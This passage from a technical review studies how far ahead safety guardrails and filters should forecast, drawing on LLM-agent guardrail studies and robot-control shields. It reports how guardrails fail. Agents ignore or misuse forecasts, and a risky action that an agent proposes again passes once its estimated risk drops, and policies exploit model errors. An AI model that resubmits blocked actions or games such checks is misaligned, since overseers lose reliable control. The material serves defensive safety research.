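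The largest improvement came on a benchmark of long plans, where attack success fell from 84.2% without a guardrail to 7.5%. The best competing guardrail reduced it to 32.3%. But Xiong and colleagues report how much useful work was completed for only one of their four benchmarks, a different one, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more harmless actions.

VANGUARD was less effective when it had to forecast early. Attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time when it was given only the first quarter of each trajectory, 17.5% with half, and 12.1% with three-quarters. An early forecast has to cover more steps with less evidence, and this test doesn't separate the two effects.

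The evidence that SafePred's long-term forecasts help is weaker. SafePred's gain in the table came on planted instructions, which Chen and colleagues class as a short-term risk. They tested long-term risks on 44 selected desktop tasks, and the unguarded agent already followed the rules on 41 of them. Their reported percentages correspond to following the rules on all 44 tasks with the full SafePred, 42 without the short-term forecast and 41 without the long-term one. Differences this small could be due to chance.

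DreamGuard did best on a benchmark of slowly developing risks. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, by an average of 3.6 steps, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. The average lead is longer than the three-step window, so some interventions came before the training labels began to rise. DreamGuard had been trained on other trajectories from the same benchmark and may partly have learned which kinds of task tend to go wrong. On another benchmark, with the same thresholds, it raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe trajectories.

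Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on the 100 security cases. It raised the share of unsafe cases that ended safely from 18.8% to 41.7%, but lowered the share of harmless cases the agent completed from 94.2% to 67.3%. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, SafePred had improved both safety and task completion, so a guardrail's gains on one test may not carry over to another. SafePred also took between 7 and 19 seconds per check in Lin and colleagues' offline tests, while DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds. An agent using a web page can usually pause that long, so slow checks are less dangerous here than in the braking car, but they make the agent slower and more expensive.

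These experiments compare some foresight with none, or one kind of forecast with another, but none runs the same guardrail at several values of N.

### Forecasting up to six actions ahead

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) reports how the reliability of risk predictions changes as models look further ahead. Seven language models judged recorded trajectories from two benchmarks, one of digital workflows with rules about access and disclosure and one of simulated household tasks. Each model received the history, the proposed next action and some safety rules. It then predicted whether the Nth action would be risky and which rules that action would break, where N = 1 is the proposed action and N = 2 is the one after it. N went up to 6 in the workflows and 3 in the household tasks.

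For several models, recall (the share of risky actions that the model flagged) dropped sharply after the first step, while overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. The models also got worse at naming the broken rule. Accuracy can hide such a drop because risky actions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 actions were risky, for example, a model that flagged nothing would still be 95% accurate.

| Forecast | Risky, flagged | Risky, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy | Recall |
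|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 40 | 10 | 40 | 910 | 95% | 80% |
| Distant action | 15 | 35 | 15 | 935 | 95% | 30% |
| Never warns | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 0% |

The distant forecast misses 25 more risky actions than the near one and raises 25 fewer false alarms, so their accuracy is the same. At both distances, half of the warnings are correct, so checking how often a warning is right wouldn't reveal the problem either.

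Recall did not fall steadily for every model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Some scores on the household tasks recovered at later steps. Giving a model the full task rules could improve its recall and help it identify which rule was broken, even when this did not produce the highest accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of forecasting. A direct forecast judges the chosen later action in one go. A step-by-step forecast writes out the continuation and builds each prediction on the last, so early mistakes can compound. Neither method was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B at N = 6 in the workflows, with the full rules, the step-by-step forecast was more accurate overall, but the direct forecast caught more of the risky actions and identified the broken rule more often.

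These forecasts are narrower than a safety check because each label covers a single action. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes a version containing personal data and then acknowledges that the operation is done. The correct label is "risky" at N = 3 and "safe" at N = 4, even though the disclosure has already happened by then. A model that predicted the disclosure one step late would be wrong at both steps. A safety check only has to determine whether anything will go wrong within N steps, so the same forecast would lead to the right decision at N = 4.

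Two other features of the test could affect the decline. The recording contains only one of the agent's possible continuations, so a reasonable forecast of a different one can count as an error. Also, only longer trajectories contain the later steps, so the models did not judge exactly the same set of trajectories at every N.

### Simulation depth in a web agent

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, varied how many steps ahead an agent simulates before acting. Their system, WebDreamer, uses a language model to describe how each candidate action would change a web page. To look further ahead, the model proposes another action on the predicted page and describes the result of that too. WebDreamer scores these simulated trajectories, executes the first action of the highest-scoring one and then observes the real page.

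The agent completed 26% of 100 tasks on real websites without simulation, and 37% when it used GPT-4o as a world model to simulate one step ahead. Simulating two or three steps still improved on no simulation, but by less than simulating one. Gu and colleagues used one step in their main experiments.

Gu and colleagues traced the decline mainly to the imagined actions. GPT-4o tended to propose actions that would help complete the task, even when the predicted page did not offer them. Every candidate then seemed to lead to progress, so the scores no longer separated good choices from bad ones. The study measured task completion, not safety, but the same bias could make a safety check miss dangers, because the harm would not appear in a simulation where every step works.

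### Advice and enforcement

Forecasts tested on the recorded trajectories could not influence anything. Zhao and colleagues also ran four models as agents in three settings. In one setting, the agent had no forecasts. In the advisory setting, it could request a forecast and then ignore it. In the enforced setting, a guardrail checked each proposed action and sent it back for revision if its predicted risk was too high. Each model made its own forecasts.

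The workflow scores measure, from 0 to 100, how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, data and disclosure. The household scores give the percentage of tasks that the agent completed and the benchmark confirmed as safe.

| Agent | Workflows: none | Advisory | Enforced | Household: none | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
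| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Advice changed the workflow safety score by between −3.41 and +2.61 points. Enforcement raised it for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but the task-completion score fell by 8.4 points for GLM, 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra and 1.2 for Qwen, and hardly changed for Gemini. In the household tasks, enforcement raised Gemini's score considerably and lowered the other three.

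Small differences in the household scores mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast on the household tasks in the advisory setting, yet it scored 5.5 points lower than without forecasts, so chance or the mere presence of the forecasting tool must have caused the difference. The workflow scores also vary between runs. Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without forecasts. But advice lowered its score in all three comparisons, once with its own forecasts and twice with another model's, so the harm from advice looks more consistent for Qwen.

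In the workflows, agents requested advice on 25% to 47% of tasks. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but their recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

Enforcement also raised average token use (tokens are the units of text that a language model processes) from about 135,000 to 850,000 per workflow, a factor of 6.3. In the household tasks, it rose by a factor of 3.2. Much of the extra text came from the agent's revisions and from repeated forecasts, each of which needed the history and rules again.

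Zhao and colleagues used the same horizon throughout these online tests. Every forecast covered the next consequence and summarised risks that might emerge later. Their study therefore doesn't show that a guardrail with a longer horizon causes more harm, although it does show that forecasts of distant actions are less reliable.

### When agents misuse a forecast

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the content of a forecast by changing what the enforced guardrail reported. The table gives some of the workflow results for Qwen3.5-27B.

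| Feedback | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real outcome from a test copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverting the forecast makes safe actions look risky and risky ones look safe. This gave the highest safety score in the table, probably because the guardrail blocked so many ordinary actions that the agent had little chance to break a rule. With Gemini, the same change produced a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Ranking by safety alone would have put these broken guardrails first.

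The test with unrelated explanations replaced only the guardrail's reasons and kept its original verdict, so the guardrail could still stop actions that the predictor had judged risky. Qwen's safety gain therefore didn't depend on a relevant explanation, but it may still have depended on the forecast. Gemini was less safe and completed fewer tasks with unrelated text than with normal feedback, so relevant explanations apparently helped it.

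In the last test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Safety was about the same as with ordinary forecasts for Qwen and GLM, and 10 points higher for Gemini. Violations still occurred with all three models. A correct report about one action doesn't show what the agent will do later, and the agent may not act on the report.

One household task shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow this. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail let the action through. The benchmark recorded a safety failure, and the agent did not complete the task.

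The danger was the same both times, and only the risk estimate changed. Returning an action for revision gives it another chance to pass, much as searching through many plans gives model errors more chances to affect which plan is chosen. If a guardrail misses a particular danger 20% of the time and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes the action three times will get it through 49% of the time.

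A forecast of no risk can also discourage further checking. In one workflow, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The predictor found no violation, and the agent took this as support for filing the report unchanged. However, the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* that agents can misuse even perfect forecasts. They tested nine models that process both images and text. In four kinds of task, including grid puzzles, navigation and robot manipulation, the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Most models completed fewer tasks on average when they had this option, although the GPT-5 models were an exception.

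The study also included questions about images, with forecasts supplied by a video generator. Across all the tasks, some models ran a simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Qian and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to difficulty in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the outcome and using it in the next decision. An advisory guardrail relies on the same abilities, so more accurate long-range forecasts may not be enough to make it effective.

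The experiment measured task success, not safety. Each simulated action also used one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent that looked ahead had fewer left for the task. This may explain part of the loss.

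## Ways to get foresight from short predictions

A safety check must account for distant harm, but it can do so without simulating every step up to that harm each time it runs. It can end a short rollout with an estimate of later safety, predict failure directly from the present state, or lengthen the rollout only when a danger lies ahead. Each method saves prediction steps at run time but introduces its own errors.

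### Summarising later safety in one number

A safety value function gives each state a number: the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if it acts as safely as possible. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers for violations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the value as

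$$V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\},$$

where f predicts the next state. The maximum picks the safest action, and the minimum keeps the worst margin along the way. If V(s) is negative, every sequence of actions ends in a violation.

Each application of the recursion extends the horizon by one step. If a designer starts with V = ℓ and applies it N times, the states with a value of at least zero are exactly those from which some plan meets the constraints for N steps, which is the set $A_N$ from the first section. Under the conditions given there, continuing the process leads to the truly safe set. The designer does this work in advance, so the running check only needs to predict one step and look up the value.

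For the braking car, the value is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/10. If the obstacle is 45 m away, keeping a speed of 20 m/s for half a second leads to a value of 35 − 40 = −5 m, so the check blocks the action. If the obstacle is 60 m away, the value is +10 m and the check allows the action. Both decisions are right after predicting only half a second, whereas the stop-required check needed to predict 4.5 s. But errors in the model used to calculate the value make the value wrong too. If the real brakes slow the car at only 4.5 m/s² and the obstacle is 52 m away, the calculated value is +2 m when it should be −2.4 m.

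A designer can't tabulate V for a robot with many joints or a camera, so a neural network has to learn it. Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted recursion that makes learning converge:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}.$$

The discount γ reintroduces a horizon. Suppose ℓ is +1 in every acceptable state and −1 in a failure, and a failure is unavoidable in k steps. The value is then $1-2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.99, it is negative for failures up to 68 steps away and positive for later ones, so a state can look safe even when failure is unavoidable. Raising the blocking threshold from 0 to 0.4 extends the range to 119 steps, but also blocks more harmless actions.

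### Safety critics

Approximate model-based shielding ends its rollouts with a different kind of value, an estimate of the future cost of violations. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) developed it in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn to play Atari games. Before the agent acts, a learned world model generates 512 continuations of the proposed action, each 15 steps long, with the agent's own policy choosing the later actions. A network called a safety critic then computes the estimate from the last state of each continuation.

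A continuation passes if its predicted cost, including the critic's estimate, is below the discounted cost of one violation at step 30. The 15-step rollouts therefore serve as a 30-step check. The action goes ahead if at least 99% of the continuations pass. Otherwise a backup policy, trained to minimise violations, chooses the action.

Goodall and Belardinelli's accuracy guarantee shows why they wanted to avoid longer rollouts, which need a more accurate model. Estimating the risk to within 9 percentage points requires next-state probabilities that are off by at most 0.6 points at every state for a 15-step rollout, and by at most 0.3 points for a 30-step one. The critic removes the need to simulate the last 15 steps, but it learns inside the same world model, so the model's errors can still affect it.

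The critic also estimates a different quantity from V. Its estimate assumes that the agent will keep following its present policy, so the shield can block an action even though an escape exists. The estimate is also an average, so the shield can admit an action that is too risky. If the discount is 0.99 and a violation counts as 1, a continuation passes when its estimate is below about 0.75. A continuation whose last state carries a 50% chance of an immediate violation has an estimate of about 0.5, so it passes. If all 512 continuations ended in such states, the shield would admit an action with a 50% risk, although its intended limit is 10%.

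In the experiments, shielding reduced violations during training in all five games. They fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in *KungFuMaster*, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in *Enduro*, where a different type of agent had 108,000 without a shield. The best scores with the shield were about as high as those without it, or higher. Each result comes from a single training run, and the comparisons don't show how much of the reduction came from the critics and how much from the 15-step rollouts.

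A shield can also get stuck in a conflict with the agent. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a simulated robot whose task policy keeps proposing the shortest route, which crosses an unsafe area. The shield keeps braking, so the robot never takes the safe way round. Goodall and Belardinelli suspected that such conflicts explained why returns varied so much, and they added penalties that teach the task policy about safety. This made learning more stable.

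### Does a safety value reduce the need for a long horizon?

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. A simulated robot arm with weakened motors had to carry a heavy load past an obstacle. Plain predictive control enforced the obstacle constraint only within the horizon, like the collision-only check. A second controller also required the last state of its plan to have a safety value of at least 0.05, which uses the value function to define a terminal safe set. A third method used the value function to correct each action the plain controller proposed. The table gives the share of 100 attempts without a collision. Each step lasts 0.04 s.

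| Horizon N | Plain predictive control | Value constraint on the last state | Value-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 | 84% | 88% | 82% |

Plain control improved by 31 percentage points between 6 and 15 steps, far more than chance could explain. The methods with a safety value were already about as safe at 6 steps as plain control was at 10. Their changes, including the filter's drop from 90% to 82%, are small enough to be due to chance.

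Wang and colleagues prove that with an exact value function and a safe starting state, a plan exists at every horizon. Their learned value function was inexact, and the solver had trouble with it. In 72 of the value-constrained controller's 83 failures, the plan stopped meeting the value constraint before the arm hit the obstacle. Raising the required value above 0.05 can make this worse, because it gives the solver a harder problem.

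The value function also takes time to evaluate. At N = 6, planning took 34 ms on average with the value constraint and 10 ms without it. At N = 15, the averages were 35 ms and 23 ms. The times with the constraint varied so widely that some plans must have taken longer than the 40 ms step. This matters little in simulation but could delay the safety check on a real system.

On a real arm, with a 12-step horizon of 0.6 s, the value-constrained controller avoided the virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for plain control and 4 for the filter. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the simulation did not exaggerate the benefit.

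### Safety values from camera images

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. For these, Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter computes the safety value inside a world model that compresses camera images into lists of numbers. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies ℓ, and the value network learns from rollouts simulated in the world model. At run time, the filter predicts one step ahead and switches to a learned safety policy if the value is too low.

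On a simulated car, where the exact answer was available, the filter wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. During training, Nakamura and colleagues started each imagined rollout from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the data. The method still depends on rollouts, but it uses them before deployment.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. The filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 in 50 attempts, and the arm completed the task in the other 40.

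What the filter learns depends on the data used to train the world model. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's model on data without any right turns, the filter raised false alarms wherever a right turn was the only escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the more dangerous error, in which the filter classifies an unfamiliar situation as safe with high confidence.

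In their example, the training data never show the car entering a forbidden area. When the model must predict what happens if the car drives in, it produces an image of the car in a familiar, safe place instead, so the classifier does not flag it. The recursion makes this error worse because its maximum favours such false escapes, just as a search through many backup plans does.

Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't help, since the false prediction does look familiar. Seo and colleagues instead test the combination of current state and action. They train several networks to predict the next compressed state and measure their disagreement, u, after removing the part that comes from ordinary randomness. They then replace the margin by

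$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. Above that limit the margin is negative, so the recursion treats the prediction as a failure. The filter learns to avoid unfamiliar situations and also any state that leads inevitably to one.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on recordings held back from training. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the filter will catch. In a version of the car task whose data contained no failures, the calibrated filter flagged 95% of unsafe states and passed 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it flagged to 43%. A filter that checked only how familiar the predicted state was flagged 56%.

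The team also tested the filter in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Uncertainty-aware, randomness not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty-aware filter prevented a third of the failures that still occurred with the ordinary filter, but it overrode the robot about five times as often. The last version, which treated randomness as unfamiliarity, had a slightly lower failure rate but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. None of these filters catches an error that all the networks share.

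### Predicting failure without a rollout

A check can also be trained on past trajectories to predict whether a failure tends to follow within a certain time, without a rollout. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) did this for a simulated four-legged robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They labelled each recorded moment by whether the robot got through a set number of subsequent steps without a failure, typically a fall, and trained five critics to predict the label from the current state and action. Their shield averages the more pessimistic predictions. If this average falls too quickly, the shield adjusts the action in the direction that raises it.

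Here, the time window of the labels takes the place of the prediction horizon. Ju and colleagues compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps (0.02 to 1 s), with five training runs for each. The robot learned on flat ground. The tests, on flat and uneven ground, added noise to its actions or pushed it harder than in training.

Every window length worked better than no shield. A window of 1 step missed slowly developing falls, and 25 steps (0.5 s) gave the most consistent results. With 50 steps, returns tended to be lower, and under some conditions the robot completed fewer runs. The paper's list of settings gives a window of 5 steps, so it isn't clear which length the main experiments used.

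Ju and colleagues attribute the decline at 50 steps to harder training and over-cautious estimates. A longer window could make estimates over-cautious because the labels record whether a fall followed, even if it was still avoidable. If a robot stumbles badly and falls 10 steps later, a 50-step window also labels the 40 steps before the stumble as unsafe, even if the robot was walking normally. Ju and colleagues reduce the weight of such early examples by 5% per step, so one 50 steps before a fall counts for about 8% as much as one at the fall. Their explanation is plausible, but they report only success and return for this comparison, so their results don't show whether false alarms rose with the window.

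They did count both kinds of error when they compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, the new critic missed 8.0% of dangers, against 16.8% for SafeFall, and warned 30 steps ahead on average instead of 12. Its false-alarm rate was higher, at 7.4% against 1.6%. Even without a rollout, a designer has to choose how far ahead the critic looks, and a longer window can make the robot perform worse.

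### Stopping where the model becomes unreliable

The methods described so far all use one horizon for every situation, although a model may be accurate for 20 steps in one and 2 in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) varies the length of training rollouts accordingly. Its algorithm, MACURA, builds on the branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues. It predicts each step with several networks and ends the rollout when their predictions differ too much.

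MACURA sets the limit from how much the model's networks have disagreed so far. After the first step of many parallel rollouts, it finds the level of disagreement that 95% of them stay below, averages this level over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a factor the designer chooses. Rollouts also end after at most 10 steps, because small errors add up even where the networks agree.

On most of the simulated robot tasks, MACURA learned faster than Janner and colleagues' method, which sets rollout lengths by a schedule. Part of the gain came from exploration, because MACURA added random variation to its actions and the other method did not. When Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA without this variation, on one task, it did much worse.

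When the limit was too loose, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. Learning also became unstable when the limit was too tight, probably because the short rollouts produced too narrow a range of experience. These experiments measured reward rather than safety.

A training algorithm can discard an unreliable prediction, but a safety check must still classify the action as safe or unsafe, so it can't simply copy the method. If the rollout stops after 4 steps and the danger lies at step 10, a check that treats the unknown part as safe will miss the danger. Treating the unknown part as unsafe, as Seo and colleagues' filter does, blocks every action whose consequences the model can't predict reliably. The check could instead apply a safety value to the last reliably predicted state, provided that the value is accurate there.

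### Looking further only when a conflict is ahead

In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control*, Mümken, Schwung and colleagues (2026) lengthen the horizon when a drone is about to meet another. Each drone plans its own path and observes its neighbours' positions. It draws a straight line through each neighbour's recent positions and calculates when the two drones will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If that distance is too small, the encounter counts as a conflict.

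The drone then plans just far enough ahead to cover the latest conflict, using between 4 and 10 steps of 0.1 s each. Two drones 4.8 m apart, flying straight at each other at 3 m/s each, will meet in 0.8 s, so both plan 8 steps ahead. If they are 12 m apart, they will meet in 2 s, which is beyond the 1 s limit, so they stay at the minimum of 4 steps.

The distance that counts as a conflict shrinks for later encounters, even though predictions become less certain with time. A safety margin that shrank this way would be dangerous, because it has to cover the prediction error. Here the distance only affects the length of the plan, and the drone repeats the test at every step, so it can detect a conflict that is still far off later.

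Changing the horizon causes two problems for the usual guarantees. The first is that the drone may have no feasible plan. When the horizon shrinks, the drone can cut the end off its previous plan, and the rest still meets the constraints. When the horizon grows, the previous plan is too short, and the method has no terminal safe set with a known controller to extend it. Mümken and colleagues therefore assume that, from every state the drones reach, a feasible plan exists for any fixed length above a calculated minimum. That minimum is 3 steps in their tests, so every length from 4 to 10 qualifies, and switching between them can't make the problem infeasible.

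The other problem is showing that the drones reach their goals. Standard proofs show that the best plan's objective value keeps falling, but this value can jump when the plan changes length. Mümken and colleagues instead track a quantity that depends only on the drones' physical state: their distances from their goals, their speeds and the sizes of their safety zones. The horizon affects this quantity only through the difference between the planned action and an ideal one. That difference has the same upper limit at every horizon, because acceleration is limited, and it vanishes near the goal. The drones therefore converge to their goals for any sequence of horizons in the range, even if the conflict predictions are wrong, as long as there are not too many drones and their plans don't affect each other too strongly.

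The guarantee doesn't cover the distance between drones. A fixed horizon of 4 steps is within the certified range, but in the most demanding open-space test, with eight drones, some drones came closer than the 0.8 m minimum in 2 of 20 runs. With the variable horizon, the drones kept the minimum distance in every run of all six scenarios. A difference between 2 and 0 in 20 runs could be chance, so the evidence that the variable horizon reduces computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves safety.

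The variable horizon averaged 4.1 to 4.5 steps, and a fixed horizon of 10 took at least 4.5 times as much computing per step. But in crowded spaces, where conflicts were constant, the variable horizon took up to 2.7 times as much computing in total as the fixed 4-step one. It was also too slow for real flight as implemented, because with four drones in open space, an average step took 172 ms to compute and the drones needed a new action every 100 ms.

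### Choosing N

The first step is to find out how far ahead the check must look to expose unavoidable harm. A designer can take failures from recordings or a simulator and work backwards to the last moment when some action would still have prevented each one. The horizon is the time from that moment to the harm, under the manoeuvre that delays the harm longest. For the braking car with an obstacle 45 m away, that is the 3.1 s to a collision with late braking, not the 2.25 s at constant speed. For a stop-required check, the horizon is the longest time that a necessary escape takes to reach the terminal safe set. If these times are too long to predict reliably, a shorter rollout with a safety value at its end is worth trying.

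The next step is to test several horizons around this length, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times it. The tests should use the same situations for every horizon, including some that differ from the training data, such as worn brakes, a slippery floor or a redesigned web page. It helps to run the comparison once with everything else unchanged and once with the model, margins and search budget adjusted to each horizon. If a long horizon does badly only in the first comparison, the problem may be the unadjusted model, margins or search budget rather than the horizon itself.

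At each horizon, the designer counts missed dangers, false alarms, uses of the fallback and late answers. Telling a false alarm from a justified block requires simulating the blocked action and searching thoroughly for a safe continuation. For delay, the slowest answers matter more than the average.

These invented figures, for 10,000 decisions at each horizon, show how the results might look. Each accident appears under one cause only.

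| N | Accidents from missed dangers | Accidents from fallback | Accidents from late answers | All accidents | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 41 | 50 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 80 |
| 15 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 150 |
| 20 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 29 | 400 |

Missed dangers alone are a misleading measure, because 20 steps does slightly better on them than 10 but causes twice as many accidents. To count false alarms too, the designer has to decide how bad they are compared with an accident. If one accident is as bad as 100 false alarms, N = 15 has the lowest total harm, by a small margin. If it is as bad as 50, N = 10 does. The difference between 13 accidents at N = 15 and 14 at N = 10 could easily be chance, so N = 10 is the sensible choice, since it needs less computation, unless more tests show a real difference.

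Rare accidents require many tests, because a check that misses none of 100 independent dangerous situations could still have a true miss rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The designer should also repeat the comparison whenever the model, the hardware or the surroundings change, since the best horizon can shift, as it did when Koller and colleagues' pendulum model got more data.
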